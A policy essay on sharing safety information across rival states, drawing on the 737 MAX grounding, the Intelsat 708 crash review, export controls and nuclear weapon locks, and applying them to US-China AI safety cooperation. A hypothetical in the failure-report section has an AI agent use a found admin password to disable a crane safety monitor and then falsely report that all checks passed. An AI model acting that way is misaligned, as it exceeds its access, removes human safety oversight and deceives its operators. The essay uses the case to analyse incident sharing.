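China's grounding of the MAX is the best evidence that a rival's regulator can act as a check. Beijing had no jobs at Boeing to protect, and its decision helped isolate the FAA. But the check came late, since both China and Europe had already let the MAX into service after the FAA certified it. In 2017 the American and Chinese regulators had also agreed to recognize each other's airworthiness standards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Such recognition saves duplicate work, but it also lets one regulator's mistake spread to the others.

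A rival bloc can check the safety of a company's aircraft only if it is also a customer. China could ground 96 Boeing aircraft because its airlines had bought them, and Boeing cared about China's opinion because it hoped to sell more. Likewise, China's Comac has to open the C919's design to EASA because it wants to sell the aircraft in Europe. EASA's head said in 2025 that certification would take another three to six years. If Comac sold only in China, foreign inspectors would have no reason or right to examine the aircraft.

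Political rivalry can weaken the safety check that foreign regulators provide, even while trade continues. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the 737 MAX until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA cleared it. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, Beijing reportedly told its airlines to stop accepting Boeing aircraft. When a government blocks a product for trade reasons, its safety warnings become easier to dismiss, even when they are correct.

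In AI, much of this check is already gone. China blocks American models from its market, as JPMorganChase notes, so its regulators can't suspend one that proves dangerous. American officials can still test Chinese models whose developers release the weights, as they did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, and publish what they find. But a warning does little harm to a Chinese developer if it has few American customers to lose.

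Robots are at an earlier stage of this separation. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots that let an attacker take control of one over Bluetooth and use it to infect others nearby. Foreign researchers can find such flaws partly because Unitree sells its robots abroad. A complete American ban on the robots would protect American buyers from future flaws in them, but fewer outsiders would have one to examine, and Unitree would have less reason to listen to those outsiders.

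Countries that buy from both blocs could preserve part of the check that foreign regulators provide. Singapore and Australia made the case against the 737 MAX more convincing because they had no airliner of their own to promote. European, Gulf and Southeast Asian governments could do the same for AI and robots if they test products from both blocs and are willing to suspend sales. But most have far less expertise in AI than they had in aviation, where they could draw on decades of experience and a shared system of accident investigation.

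## What do export controls do to the sharing of safety information?

Crash investigators have to discuss how the machine works, and export-control law may treat that discussion as a transfer of technology when some of the engineers come from a rival state. In 1996 American engineers reviewed China's investigation of a rocket that had crashed beside a village, and their companies later paid tens of millions of dollars in export-control penalties. Some safety measures require less sharing. A regulator, for example, can ground a rival's aircraft without telling anyone how to repair it.

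### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members kept common lists of military and dual-use goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc needed every other member's consent, so Washington could block a sale by a French or Japanese company. The restrictions depended on politics as well as technology. From 1983, the Reagan administration let China buy militarily useful goods that it still denied to the Soviet Union, according to *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb, 2005).

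In November 1993, with the Cold War over, CoCom's members agreed to disband it. Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in September 1996 and includes Russia but not China. It is much looser than CoCom was. Members agree on control lists and tell one another about some of their sales, but each decides alone what to license.

The United States also has its own rules, and two departments administer them. The State Department licenses arms under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and, as Lamb describes the law, considers only national security. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods and also weighs trade and other economic interests, so companies usually prefer to deal with Commerce.

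The arms rules cover advice as well as objects. An American who helps foreigners design, build, test, repair or use a listed item, such as a rocket, is performing a "defense service" and needs a license, even if the advice contains no secrets. State Department officials have given the example of an encyclopedia article. Giving one to a foreigner requires no license, but an experienced engineer who brings the same article into a technical discussion may be performing a defense service.

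Lamb questions the purpose of a rule that can apply even when no secret information is shared. The best defense of the rule is that an expert who knows which public fact matters can save someone else months of work. Good accident investigators are useful for the same reason, so the rule covers safety advice almost by definition.

### The crash of Intelsat 708

In the 1990s, satellite owners often launched American-built satellites on China's Long March rockets because they were cheap. A 1993 agreement between the two governments barred American companies from giving any help that might improve the rockets. Two launches, in December 1992 and January 1995, destroyed satellites built by the American company Hughes.

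On February 15, 1996, the first Long March 3B took off from Xichang, in southwestern China, carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by Space Systems/Loral. The rocket tipped over before it cleared the launch tower and hit a hillside 22 seconds later. The explosion destroyed a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other estimates are about 100.

China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launches, announced on February 27 that the fault was in the rocket's inertial measurement unit, which measures the rocket's orientation. Insurers had already paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese failures. In March they refused to cover the upcoming launch of another satellite, Apstar 1A, on an older Long March model unless outsiders reviewed the investigation.

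Great Wall asked a senior Loral engineer, Wah Lim, to lead the review. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and the German company Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with retired experts from other organizations. They met Chinese engineers in California in late April and in Beijing on April 30 and May 1.

The inertial measurement unit holds its sensors steady inside a set of pivoting frames, and small motors turn the frames as the rocket moves. The Chinese team believed that a wire to the inner frame's motor had broken and then repeatedly reconnected. That would explain why the rocket had veered three times, but the team had reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight. It had also dismissed a reading from another part, the follow-up frame, that stayed flat when it should have swung back and forth.

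The reviewers thought a single break that never reconnected was a simpler explanation, and that the break could be outside the inner frame. They asked China to explain the flat signal and to run tests that could account for the whole flight. Their report, about 200 pages long, also recommended better factory quality control and raised concerns about launch site safety.

### How the report reached China without a license

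Loral had a license to export the satellite but none to investigate the rocket. On April 11 an outside member of the company's security committee advised sending any report to the State Department before the Chinese saw it, but nobody was assigned to tell Lim. When the reviewers first met, a Loral manager told them they had no license but could ask questions, accept or reject China's conclusions, and discuss public information. State Department officials later said the advice about public information was wrong.

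Loral faxed a draft of the report to Great Wall on May 7 and the final version on May 10. Loral's export manager later said that on the morning of May 10 the committee's secretary had agreed not to send the report without government approval. A few days later a Pentagon export analyst read about the fax in the trade newspaper Space News and called Loral's Washington office. The government then ordered Loral and Hughes to stop work on the review.

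China began testing the follow-up frame on about May 20, according to documents that Great Wall later showed Loral. In September it dropped its original explanation. It eventually concluded that joints between gold and aluminum had deteriorated inside a power amplifier for the follow-up frame, cutting off the current. By April 1997 China had announced 44 corrective actions, including discarding the remaining amplifiers from the same batch. The Long March 3B flew successfully that August.

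Insurers could stop the next launch by refusing to cover it, so they got a second opinion that neither government had asked for. Only a customer or insurer that both sides need has this kind of leverage.

### Did the Americans find the fault?

China denied that the reviewers had helped its engineers. *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts*, the Chinese government's 1999 reply to its American critics, says that the engineers had listed a fault in the follow-up frame among four possibilities by the end of March, decided on April 9 to simulate it, and began writing the test plan on April 16, before the reviewers' first meeting. It also says that the reviewers worked for only four days, with limited material, and introduced no technology. According to the reply, the cause was poor welding of an electronic part and had nothing to do with the rocket's design.

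China had given a different account at the time. In mid-April it told insurers that the fault was in the inner frame, and in Beijing it gave the reviewers a chart that ruled out everything else. *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts* explains that China showed outsiders only results that tests had confirmed. But tests had not confirmed the inner-frame theory, which accounted for about a third of the flight.

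Still, the timing gives China's claim some support. According to the Chinese account, preparing the simulation took about a month because engineers had to write flight software and make special equipment. If testing began ten days after the final report arrived, some of that work probably started before the report arrived. Most likely, China had not ruled out the alternative, and the reviewers led it to make the alternative a priority. An American interagency team reached a similarly cautious conclusion in 1998, when it found that China may have discovered the cause sooner because of the report.

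Without the review, China might have repaired the wrong part and flown again with amplifiers from the bad batch. The interagency team thought the advice could have prevented another failure, since three versions of the Long March used the same guidance system. Preventing another failure would have benefited people living near Xichang as much as the insurers.

### Did the advice improve China's missiles?

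The Pentagon's concern was reasonable because China's Long March rockets and long-range missiles grew out of the same program. Kan (2003) notes in *China*, a report for Congress, that the CSS-4 intercontinental missile was also the booster for the Long March 2, 3 and 4 series. An engineer who learns to investigate rocket failures can use the same methods on missile failures.

Reliability is also a military capability. A country that wants 90 working missiles needs 120 if three-quarters of its missiles work, but only 100 if nine in ten do. Better failure analysis could therefore strengthen a missile force without improving the missiles' range or accuracy.

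In 1997 the Pentagon's export office concluded that Loral and Hughes had committed a serious violation and that their help would probably make Chinese rockets and missiles more reliable. An interagency team worried most about China's exposure to Western diagnostic methods, but thought the Long March 3B's guidance system was unlikely to be used in future long-range missiles. In 1996 the CIA, which looked only at the risk to missile technology, had found no significant transfer.

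Writers still disagree about whether these assessments found harm to national security. Lamb says that none found actual harm, but Kan cites reports that at least three classified studies did find harm. The published excerpts mostly describe what the advice "could" do or was "likely" to do, which is consistent with both readings.

Loral said in 1998 that it had conveyed no significant technology and that Chinese engineers had found the faulty joint alone. The Chinese government also said that the review had made little difference. Both had an interest in saying so, because Loral faced penalties and China faced accusations of theft.

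China's launch record after 1996 doesn't show whether the American advice helped. Kan counts 27 consecutive launches from October 1996 through 2002 that China reported as successful, as one would expect if the advice had helped. But China had also corrected many other things, and one of its older rockets, the Long March 2C, had flown 14 times in a row without failure before the Americans took part in any of the disputed reviews of 1995 and 1996.

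### What the penalties taught companies

Loral settled with the State Department in January 2002 for $20 million. According to Lamb, $14 million went to the government and $6 million to improving the company's compliance. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, settled in March 2003 for $32 million. Of that, $20 million went to the government and $8 million to future compliance work, and the remaining $4 million was credit for work already done. The Justice Department never filed criminal charges.

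The second settlement also covered the failure of January 1995, and in that case Hughes had asked for permission. Hughes believed high winds had damaged the rocket's nose cone and wanted to persuade Chinese engineers to strengthen the cone. Commerce officials first told Hughes that anything that could improve the rocket was a matter for the State Department. One official later approved the exchange, wrongly assuming the nose cone was part of the satellite. Hughes did not correct the mistake or apply to the State Department. China never accepted Hughes's diagnosis and blamed the way the satellite and rocket had vibrated together.

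Hughes may have had little hope of State Department approval. In its 2002 charges, the department quoted Hughes as concluding after the 1992 failure that officials would almost certainly refuse a license if there was any chance of helping Chinese missiles. Hughes disputed the department's account of their discussions. But a company that expects a refusal has little reason to apply, even if its information could prevent another crash.

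Saying nothing is the safest course for such a company. On April 3, 1996, a week before Great Wall approached Lim, Loral proposed license terms for two other Chinese launches. Under those terms, its staff would neither comment nor ask questions during any failure analysis. A company that followed that rule would have stayed within the law, but it would not have corrected a wrong diagnosis.

Congress made the rules stricter. Satellite licensing had gradually moved to the Commerce Department, but a law signed in October 1998 returned it to the State Department from March 15, 1999, and classified all communications satellites as munitions. American arms rules also came to state explicitly that Americans need a license to help investigate a failed foreign launch. A 1999 report by the House committee that examined the affair, led by Christopher Cox, also disrupted exchanges between American and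 Chinese nuclear laboratories.

Lamb argues that the policy hurt American industry more than it hurt China. American companies' share of the satellite component market fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999, while European manufacturers began to advertise satellites free of American parts. The 1999 law cannot explain most of that fall, because it took effect only in the final year, but it gave customers another reason to buy elsewhere. In 2014 Washington moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list but kept the ban on exporting them to China.

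The effect on safety is harder to see. Kan reports that China had no commercial satellite launches between 2000 and October 2003, so there were few foreign customers to demand a review. Yet Chinese rockets kept flying successfully. Losing foreign advice evidently need not make a rival's machines less safe, if the rival has good engineers and its own reasons to avoid failure. The greater danger is that its engineers reach the wrong conclusion and nobody outside can object.

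### What American controls on AI cover

The US government controls chips more tightly than anything else in AI. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to data centers anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media.

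Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Testing a finished model usually takes much less computing than training one, so the rule still allows some safety work on rented chips.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials fear the chips will be diverted to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports. The Commerce Department announced the rule on November 15, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology, so joining an American-led bloc does not guarantee open access to American chips.

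Controls on model weights have loosened. In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export category for the weights of some advanced closed models. The category never covered published weights. The next administration never enforced it, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls this a critical period for deciding how to regulate weights and says it is unclear whether American law would protect them as speech.

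Export law can still apply to closed models after the removal. The Commerce Department can still require a license when a product is going to a foreign military or a company it has blacklisted, and it can impose requirements on individual companies by letter. Export controls had already contributed to Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5.

The rules on technical help depend on its subject. An American needs a license to support advanced chip production in China, but no general rule forbids advising a Chinese company on how to train a chatbot. If the AI is part of a weapon, the arms rules apply and the advice counts as a defense service. The Commerce Department's controls don't cover published research. The arms rules don't cover published information either, but they still restrict experts from helping foreigners use it.

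These controls could still change quickly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between trading controls away in deals with China and enforcing them strictly. It says a middle path is more likely. A company cannot be sure that a long-term safety exchange with Chinese engineers would remain legal.

### What China controls

Since 2020, China has restricted the export of some AI techniques, such as speech synthesis and personalized recommendations. But Chinese developers still publish the weights of many of their best models, and Beijing has been much stricter about the movement of people.

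China has long limited foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies, according to 정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*. In 2026 it extended these limits to leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

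The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that on September 15 China introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security. Officials had become more worried about losing technology after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion. Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo the purchase.

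Travel limits matter for safety because people pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how they cannot fully write down, by working together. For example, an experienced tester may sense that a model's answers look too clean but be unable to explain how to spot this. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an analyst named Li says that growing barriers to movement stop this "tacit layer" from moving. Li expects famous researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. But China's new limits apply to some famous researchers, so the loss may be wider than Li suggests.

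Video calls and published papers can replace some of this contact. But the reviewers of the Long March crash learned a good deal by asking questions in person, and even then they struggled when interpreters did not understand the technology.

### Could a safety report need a license?

Most published safety evaluations need no U.S. export license, because the Commerce Department does not control published information. A private report about an ordinary commercial model would usually not need one either, because no export category now covers such models. Two companies could therefore share a good deal of information about failures without a license.

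An American company needs a license to send unpublished technical information to a Chinese organization on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a security blacklist. The department added Z.ai, one of China's leading AI developers, in January 2025. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that has helped organize international discussions of AI safety. If an American developer discovered a dangerous fault in one of Z.ai's models, it could more easily publish the details where criminals could read them than send them to Z.ai in confidence.

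To test whether a model can help someone produce a nerve agent, evaluators need correct answers to grade it against, and those answers may be controlled technology. A report could give the model's score without the questions, but then a recipient could not repeat the test.

Chinese law also limits the sharing of safety information. Since 2021, anyone in China who finds an undisclosed software flaw may tell the company that makes the product, but may not share the details with other foreign organizations. A Chinese laboratory whose AI found a flaw in American software could warn the manufacturer, but an international center that collects such reports would have to wait. Incident records may also contain users' data, which Beijing is reluctant to let out of the country. According to InternetUA, Gizmodo reported in September that regulators were investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI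 had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude.

Governments can exempt safety information from export controls, as they did in computer security. In 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed to control some technology for breaking into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording would also cover ordinary warnings about flaws, which often have to show how an attack works. In 2017 the members exempted information that people exchange to fix a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and the United States later adopted the exemption. The change took four years and pressure from an industry that shares such information every day.

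### Dividing up a failure report

A similar exemption for AI would have to specify what people may share, which could be difficult. Suppose an American company's AI agent maintains the software at a container port. One night it has to finish an update by 6 a.m., but a safety monitor on the cranes keeps interrupting the work. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to turn the monitor off. The cranes run for two hours without collision alarms. In the morning the agent reports that every safety check has passed.

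Nobody is hurt, and the developer investigates. It wants to warn a Chinese company whose agents work at other ports, but a government lawyer asks whether the warning would also help that company build better AI. The answer is different for each part of the developer's report.

| Part of the report | At the port | Help to a rival's capability | Closest match in the Intelsat 708 case |
|---|---|---|---|
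| Symptom | An agent short of time disabled a safety monitor and hid it | Very little | The rocket veered three times and one signal stayed flat |
| Reproducing test | A simulated port with a password left within reach | Some, especially if there are many such tests | A simulation of the entire 22-second flight |
| Diagnostic method | Tools that trace the behavior to a stage of training | A lot | Western methods of failure analysis |
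| Fix | Lock the monitor, and retrain the agent | None from the lock, some from the retraining | Discard the bad amplifiers |

Sharing the symptom reveals almost nothing new, since customers already know roughly what the agent can do. It is also the most urgent part to share. A port that receives the warning can check its monitors that afternoon without knowing how the developer trains its models.

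The test is more sensitive. It contains a realistic imitation of a port's network and a program that scores what the agent does. Developers use the same combination to train agents by trial and error, and tilmanr and Schaeffer list purchased training environments of this kind among the American sources of China's capability. One simulated port would help a rival little, but a thousand varied ones could help a lot. The developer could reduce the risk by letting a neutral laboratory run the test on the Chinese agent and return only the results.

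Sharing the diagnostic method would help the rival most. Suppose the developer compared saved copies of its model from different stages of training and found that the behavior began after a set of tasks in which an automatic grader rewarded finishing on time and never checked whether the monitor was still running. The rival could use the same tools to find the cause of almost any fault, including ones that merely make a product annoying. The interagency team had the same worry about the rocket review in 1998. The developer can give a useful warning without sharing these tools.

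The first part of the fix is to lock the monitor so that no agent can switch it off. Any port can do this, and it reveals nothing about the model. The second part is to retrain the agent with a better grader, which deals with the cause, but a full account of the retraining would show how the developer trains agents. Sharing only the advice that graders should check whether safety systems are still running might provide much of the safety benefit and reveal little about the training.

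The division is harder to draw in practice. One of the most useful things the reviewers of the Long March crash did was to insist that a flat signal in China's own data needed an explanation. They gave China no design for a better guidance system. But a remark about a symptom can help engineers who are close to an answer more than a set of tools would, and a government lawyer would struggle to predict which remark will do so.

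A Chinese AI agent that does not interfere with safety monitors is also a better product, just as a rocket that is less likely to crash into a village is a better rocket. Officials who refuse to share anything that improves a rival's system will therefore withhold most safety information. To avoid this, they would need to weigh the help to the rival against the harm that withholding the information could cause, including harm to foreigners and to Americans who use the rival's product. The arms rules do not require that comparison, but the Commerce Department's broader test allows it.

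The computer-security exemption avoids part of the problem by protecting exchanges with the people responsible for a repair, when the purpose is to make that repair. This would suit a closed model, which one company can correct for all its customers. It would work less well for an open-weight model that thousands of operators run on their own machines, because each operator would be responsible for repairing its own copy and some might be on the Entity List.

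## Which safety technologies have rival states shared?

Governments have had to decide whether to help rivals make even nuclear weapons safer. The United States told the Soviet Union about the locks on American warheads and later worked with Russia on warhead safety. It refused similar help to China and Pakistan. These decisions are relevant to AI because the technology involved was both a safeguard and a military secret.

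### Why give an enemy a lock?

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon cannot arm without the code, so a rogue officer or a thief cannot use it. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and very few Americans guarding them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO.

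Similar locks on Soviet weapons would also have protected Americans. A missile that a Soviet officer fired without orders would have done as much damage as one Moscow had ordered, and Washington might have responded as if the attack were deliberate. The locks do little to weaken the country that installs them, because its leaders can send the code when they want to use the weapons.

### Simple devices and complex ones

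In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why states share safety technology with some rivals and withhold it from others. Ding argues that the answer depends partly on how complex the technology is. A state can share a simple device just by telling a rival that it exists and roughly what it does. The rival's engineers can work out the rest, and the description reveals little about the sharer's own weapons.

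The earliest warhead locks were simple, essentially combination locks on the arming circuit. Later ones sat deep inside the warhead, blocked repeated guesses and could disable the weapon if someone tampered with them. To install such a lock, engineers need to know how it interacts with the rest of the warhead. Much of that knowledge is tacit, and experienced engineers would find it hard to teach without revealing how their own warheads work or how someone might get around their locks.

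Ding therefore expects rivals to share complex safety technology only if their engineers already know each other. Such engineers can judge what the other side needs, and they have learned how to discuss it without giving away secrets. Ding tests this on four American decisions.

| Country | Years | Technology | Contact between weapons engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Early, simple locks | Very little | Shared |
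| China | 1990–1999 | Complex locks and related safety features | Visits, but little joint work | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Very little | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex warhead safety and security | Extensive joint work | Shared |

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. He disclosed no designs, but he let Soviet officials know what the locks were for. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, though it is unclear how much the disclosure influenced that decision.

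In December 1994 the United States and Russia signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. American and Soviet scientists had jointly measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, and the directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories had begun exchanging visits in 1992. The breakup of the Soviet Union had made theft a pressing danger, so the laboratories also worked together to protect weapons and nuclear material.

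Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, the New York Times reported in 2007. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles and training, among other things, but the United States did not share the locks it uses to prevent unauthorized use of its own nuclear weapons. American officials worried that sharing them might break the law and reveal too much about the design of American weapons. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

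### China asks for help

China's requests began before the period Ding studied. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s and brought home a request for help with permissive action links. According to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, the Department of Energy refused because, it said, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very shortsighted.

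Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and led much of the later contact with China. In October 1994 he and four colleagues visited China's main weapons laboratory in Mianyang. They had concluded that China kept its warheads safe mainly through careful handling, because the warheads lacked some safety features, apparently including one-point safety. A one-point-safe weapon will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its explosives go off at any single point.

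Chinese scientists told the visitors they were interested in working together on weapons safety, and Hecker recommended the collaboration to Washington. The State Department chose to begin with nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, which are less sensitive than weapons safety. Officials from six government bodies supervised the exchanges. Their concerns included Chinese espionage and China's possible links to weapons programs in Pakistan and North Korea.

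The exchanges still produced some practical work. In June 1998 American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and track nuclear materials. Hecker's colleagues hoped that such projects would build enough trust to discuss warheads.

### The Cox Report ends the exchanges

The House committee under Christopher Cox first investigated the satellite launches, including Intelsat 708, and extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories in October 1998. Its report, completed in classified form in January 1999, accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. In March the New York Times reported on suspected spying at Los Alamos, and the government fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

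That April, a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the intelligence agencies. It agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, but thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also said that contact between the laboratories could be valuable for safety, and recommended a separate assessment of its benefits and risks. Hecker says the government ignored that advice. China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories, while Congress and American agencies discouraged their scientists from seeking it.

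An attempt to resume the exchanges failed over the wording of a letter. In 2004 Chinese officials asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the agency responsible for the American laboratories, persuaded the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hecker learned that the Cox Report had humiliated senior Chinese weapons scientists, because many people in China believed its claim that the scientists had relied on stolen designs.

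The United States and China continued to cooperate outside the weapons laboratories. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists better protected radioactive materials at 11 facilities. The two governments also set up a nuclear security training center near Beijing, which opened in 2016. These projects guarded against terrorists and thieves, whom both governments feared, and did not require either side to discuss its warheads.

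Hecker's account is not neutral, because he helped create the program he defends and worked at the laboratory that the Cox Report accused. But it includes evidence that the refusals had less effect on China's weapons than either side of the argument might expect. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had helped China with locks. In July 1996, China tested a warhead with explosives less likely to go off by accident. The same series of tests helped China make its warheads smaller and lighter.

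### Does contact between engineers explain the decisions?

Ding's theory fits all four outcomes, but the history of laboratory visits suggests a problem with its causal explanation. Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, and a delegation from the weapons program came in 1988. American and Russian laboratory directors had been visiting each other for less than three years when their governments signed the warhead agreement. If the length of contact determined the outcome, China should have been ahead of Russia.

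The quality of the contact may have mattered more than its length. American and Russian scientists worked together as equals because both countries had conducted hundreds of nuclear tests. China had conducted fewer than 50, so it would have learned more than it taught. Some of the visits had a second purpose, since three of the five Americans who toured Chinese weapons sites in 1990 worked in intelligence.

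But Washington also decided how much contact to allow. It encouraged direct work with Russian laboratories and closely supervised the Chinese program. So the weak ties with Chinese engineers may have been partly a result of the political decision to withhold help, rather than a cause of it. Ding may still be right that engineers who haven't worked together will struggle to transfer a complex device even after their governments approve, but this doesn't explain why governments let some engineers work together.

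The obvious alternative explanation is political risk. Helping Russia in the 1990s was fairly easy to defend, since the Cold War was over and loose warheads were widely feared. Helping China became much harder to defend after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the spying accusations ten years later. The Soviet case fits less well, because McNaughton spoke when relations were about as dangerous as they have ever been. But a speech did not require Kennedy to ask Congress for money or send engineers to Moscow, so the simplicity of the device may have kept the political risk low.

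Another explanation is that safer weapons can encourage riskier behavior. A government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons among more units and keep them ready to fire. This was a serious concern in Pakistan, which could make its warheads more secure by storing them in pieces. The same concern would have been a reason not to tell the Soviet Union about the locks, but Washington did, apparently because American officials considered Soviet weapons without locks the greater danger.

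The recipient's fear of hidden access is consistent with Pakistan's case but does not explain China's, since China asked for the technology. The fear does help explain why concepts are easier to share than equipment, since a country that builds its own lock from a general description has no reason to suspect that it contains a foreign switch.

Going by the law, one would have predicted three of the four decisions. The Nonproliferation Treaty did not exist in 1962. It recognizes Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states, but not Pakistan, and it bans helping a country like Pakistan make nuclear weapons. The treaty is a weaker reason for refusing China, since a lock is not a weapon. Officials who cited it to Agnew may have wanted to end the discussion.

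Four cases are too few to settle the question. The United States made all four decisions. Only one involved a simple device, so the claim that rivals can share simple devices without established contact rests on a single speech. Political friendliness and contact between engineers also rose and fell together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The cases do support the more modest conclusions that rivalry alone does not rule out sharing and that a safety idea is easier to share than a safety system.

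A fifth case suggests a way to share a complex system without handing over its design. In the 1970s the United States secretly helped France improve its nuclear weapons through what officials called negative guidance. French scientists described what they planned to do, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. France was an ally, so the case is weak evidence of whether rivals would agree to this. But the method resembles the Long March crash review, in which the reviewers asked why a signal was flat.

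### Sorting AI safety methods

The nuclear cases suggest two questions to ask about any AI safety method. How much must the recipient learn that a document can't explain, and how much does the sharer reveal about its own system?

| Method | Knowledge beyond a written description | What sharing reveals | Easiest way to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alert | Very little | That a system failed, and roughly how | A message |
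| Rule requiring human approval | Some, to make it hard to bypass | Little, unless it includes details of the security system | A published standard |
| Evaluation procedure | Experience in bringing out a model's full abilities | Which dangers the tester looks for and may miss | Publish the method, keep the questions private |
| Interpretability tool | A lot of practice, and access to the model's weights | Little on an open-weight model, a lot on a closed one | Joint work on an open-weight model |
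| Alignment training | A great deal | Training data, grading methods and how the developer builds models | General ideas only |

An incident alert, like the warning about the port's safety monitor, is the easiest to share. But it can embarrass the developer or help an attacker, so the developer may prefer to fix the fault first.

Rules requiring human approval are the closest thing in AI to a permissive action link, the code lock on a nuclear weapon. A developer could, for example, require two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights, or stop an agent from changing a safety system until a person enters a code. Either rule can be stated in a sentence, and a company can adopt it without learning anything about a rival's model. But an AI agent, unlike a warhead, might try to find the code, so engineers have to test the lock against the agent it controls. The results of those tests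 would be more sensitive than the rule.

The UK's AI Security Institute published its testing software, Inspect, in 2024, and anyone can use it. But testers need skill to bring out everything a model can do. One team may find a dangerous ability that another misses with the same test, because it gave the model better tools and more attempts. If American testers considered a Chinese evaluation careless, the two teams would need to test the same model and compare their work, since sharing the software again would not help.

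Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its internal calculations. Some have released tools for open-weight models, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope in 2024. The tools take practice to use well, and their results are easy to misread. Researchers from rival states could still learn to use them together on a published model without exposing either side's most advanced one. This is an advantage over nuclear weapons, because no state lets foreign engineers take apart a modern warhead.

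Alignment training, which tries to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, is the hardest to share. Published papers explain the main ideas. For example, Anthropic's 2022 paper on constitutional AI describes how a model can criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles. But making this work in a frontier model depends on many choices about data and grading that developers keep private.

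Methods that make an AI model safer can also make it more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI from human judgments of its behavior, partly to make it safer. The technique later helped turn language models into ChatGPT.

This sorting may not last. Permissive action links became harder to share as they improved, and AI evaluations are changing in a similar way as testers move from written questions to large simulated workplaces. Rivals that want a common method for testing agents will probably find it easier to agree on one while the tests are still fairly simple.

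AI safety also differs from warhead safety in who holds the knowledge. The United States could decide in 1962 what to say about the locks on its nuclear weapons because the government owned them. Most AI safety methods belong to companies or appear in public papers, so many ideas reach rival states without anyone deciding to send them.

### Where published proposals agree

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws directly on the example of permissive action links. RAND argues that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer to protect itself, but worries that technical help could improve Chinese AI. It suggests that cooperating on incident reporting and risk management protocols may be less risky than technical work. Both are near the top of the table, so RAND's advice is largely consistent with the nuclear comparison.

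RAND also notes that earlier engagement between experts can make later cooperation possible, which is in tension with its preference for avoiding technical subjects. Diplomats can negotiate a form for reporting incidents, but that will not teach engineers to work together on a difficult fault.

A 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, finds shared protocols suitable for cooperation, as RAND does, but also recommends research into verification, or ways to check that another country or company is keeping a promise about its AI. An example would be a device that shows how much computing a data center has used, but not what for.

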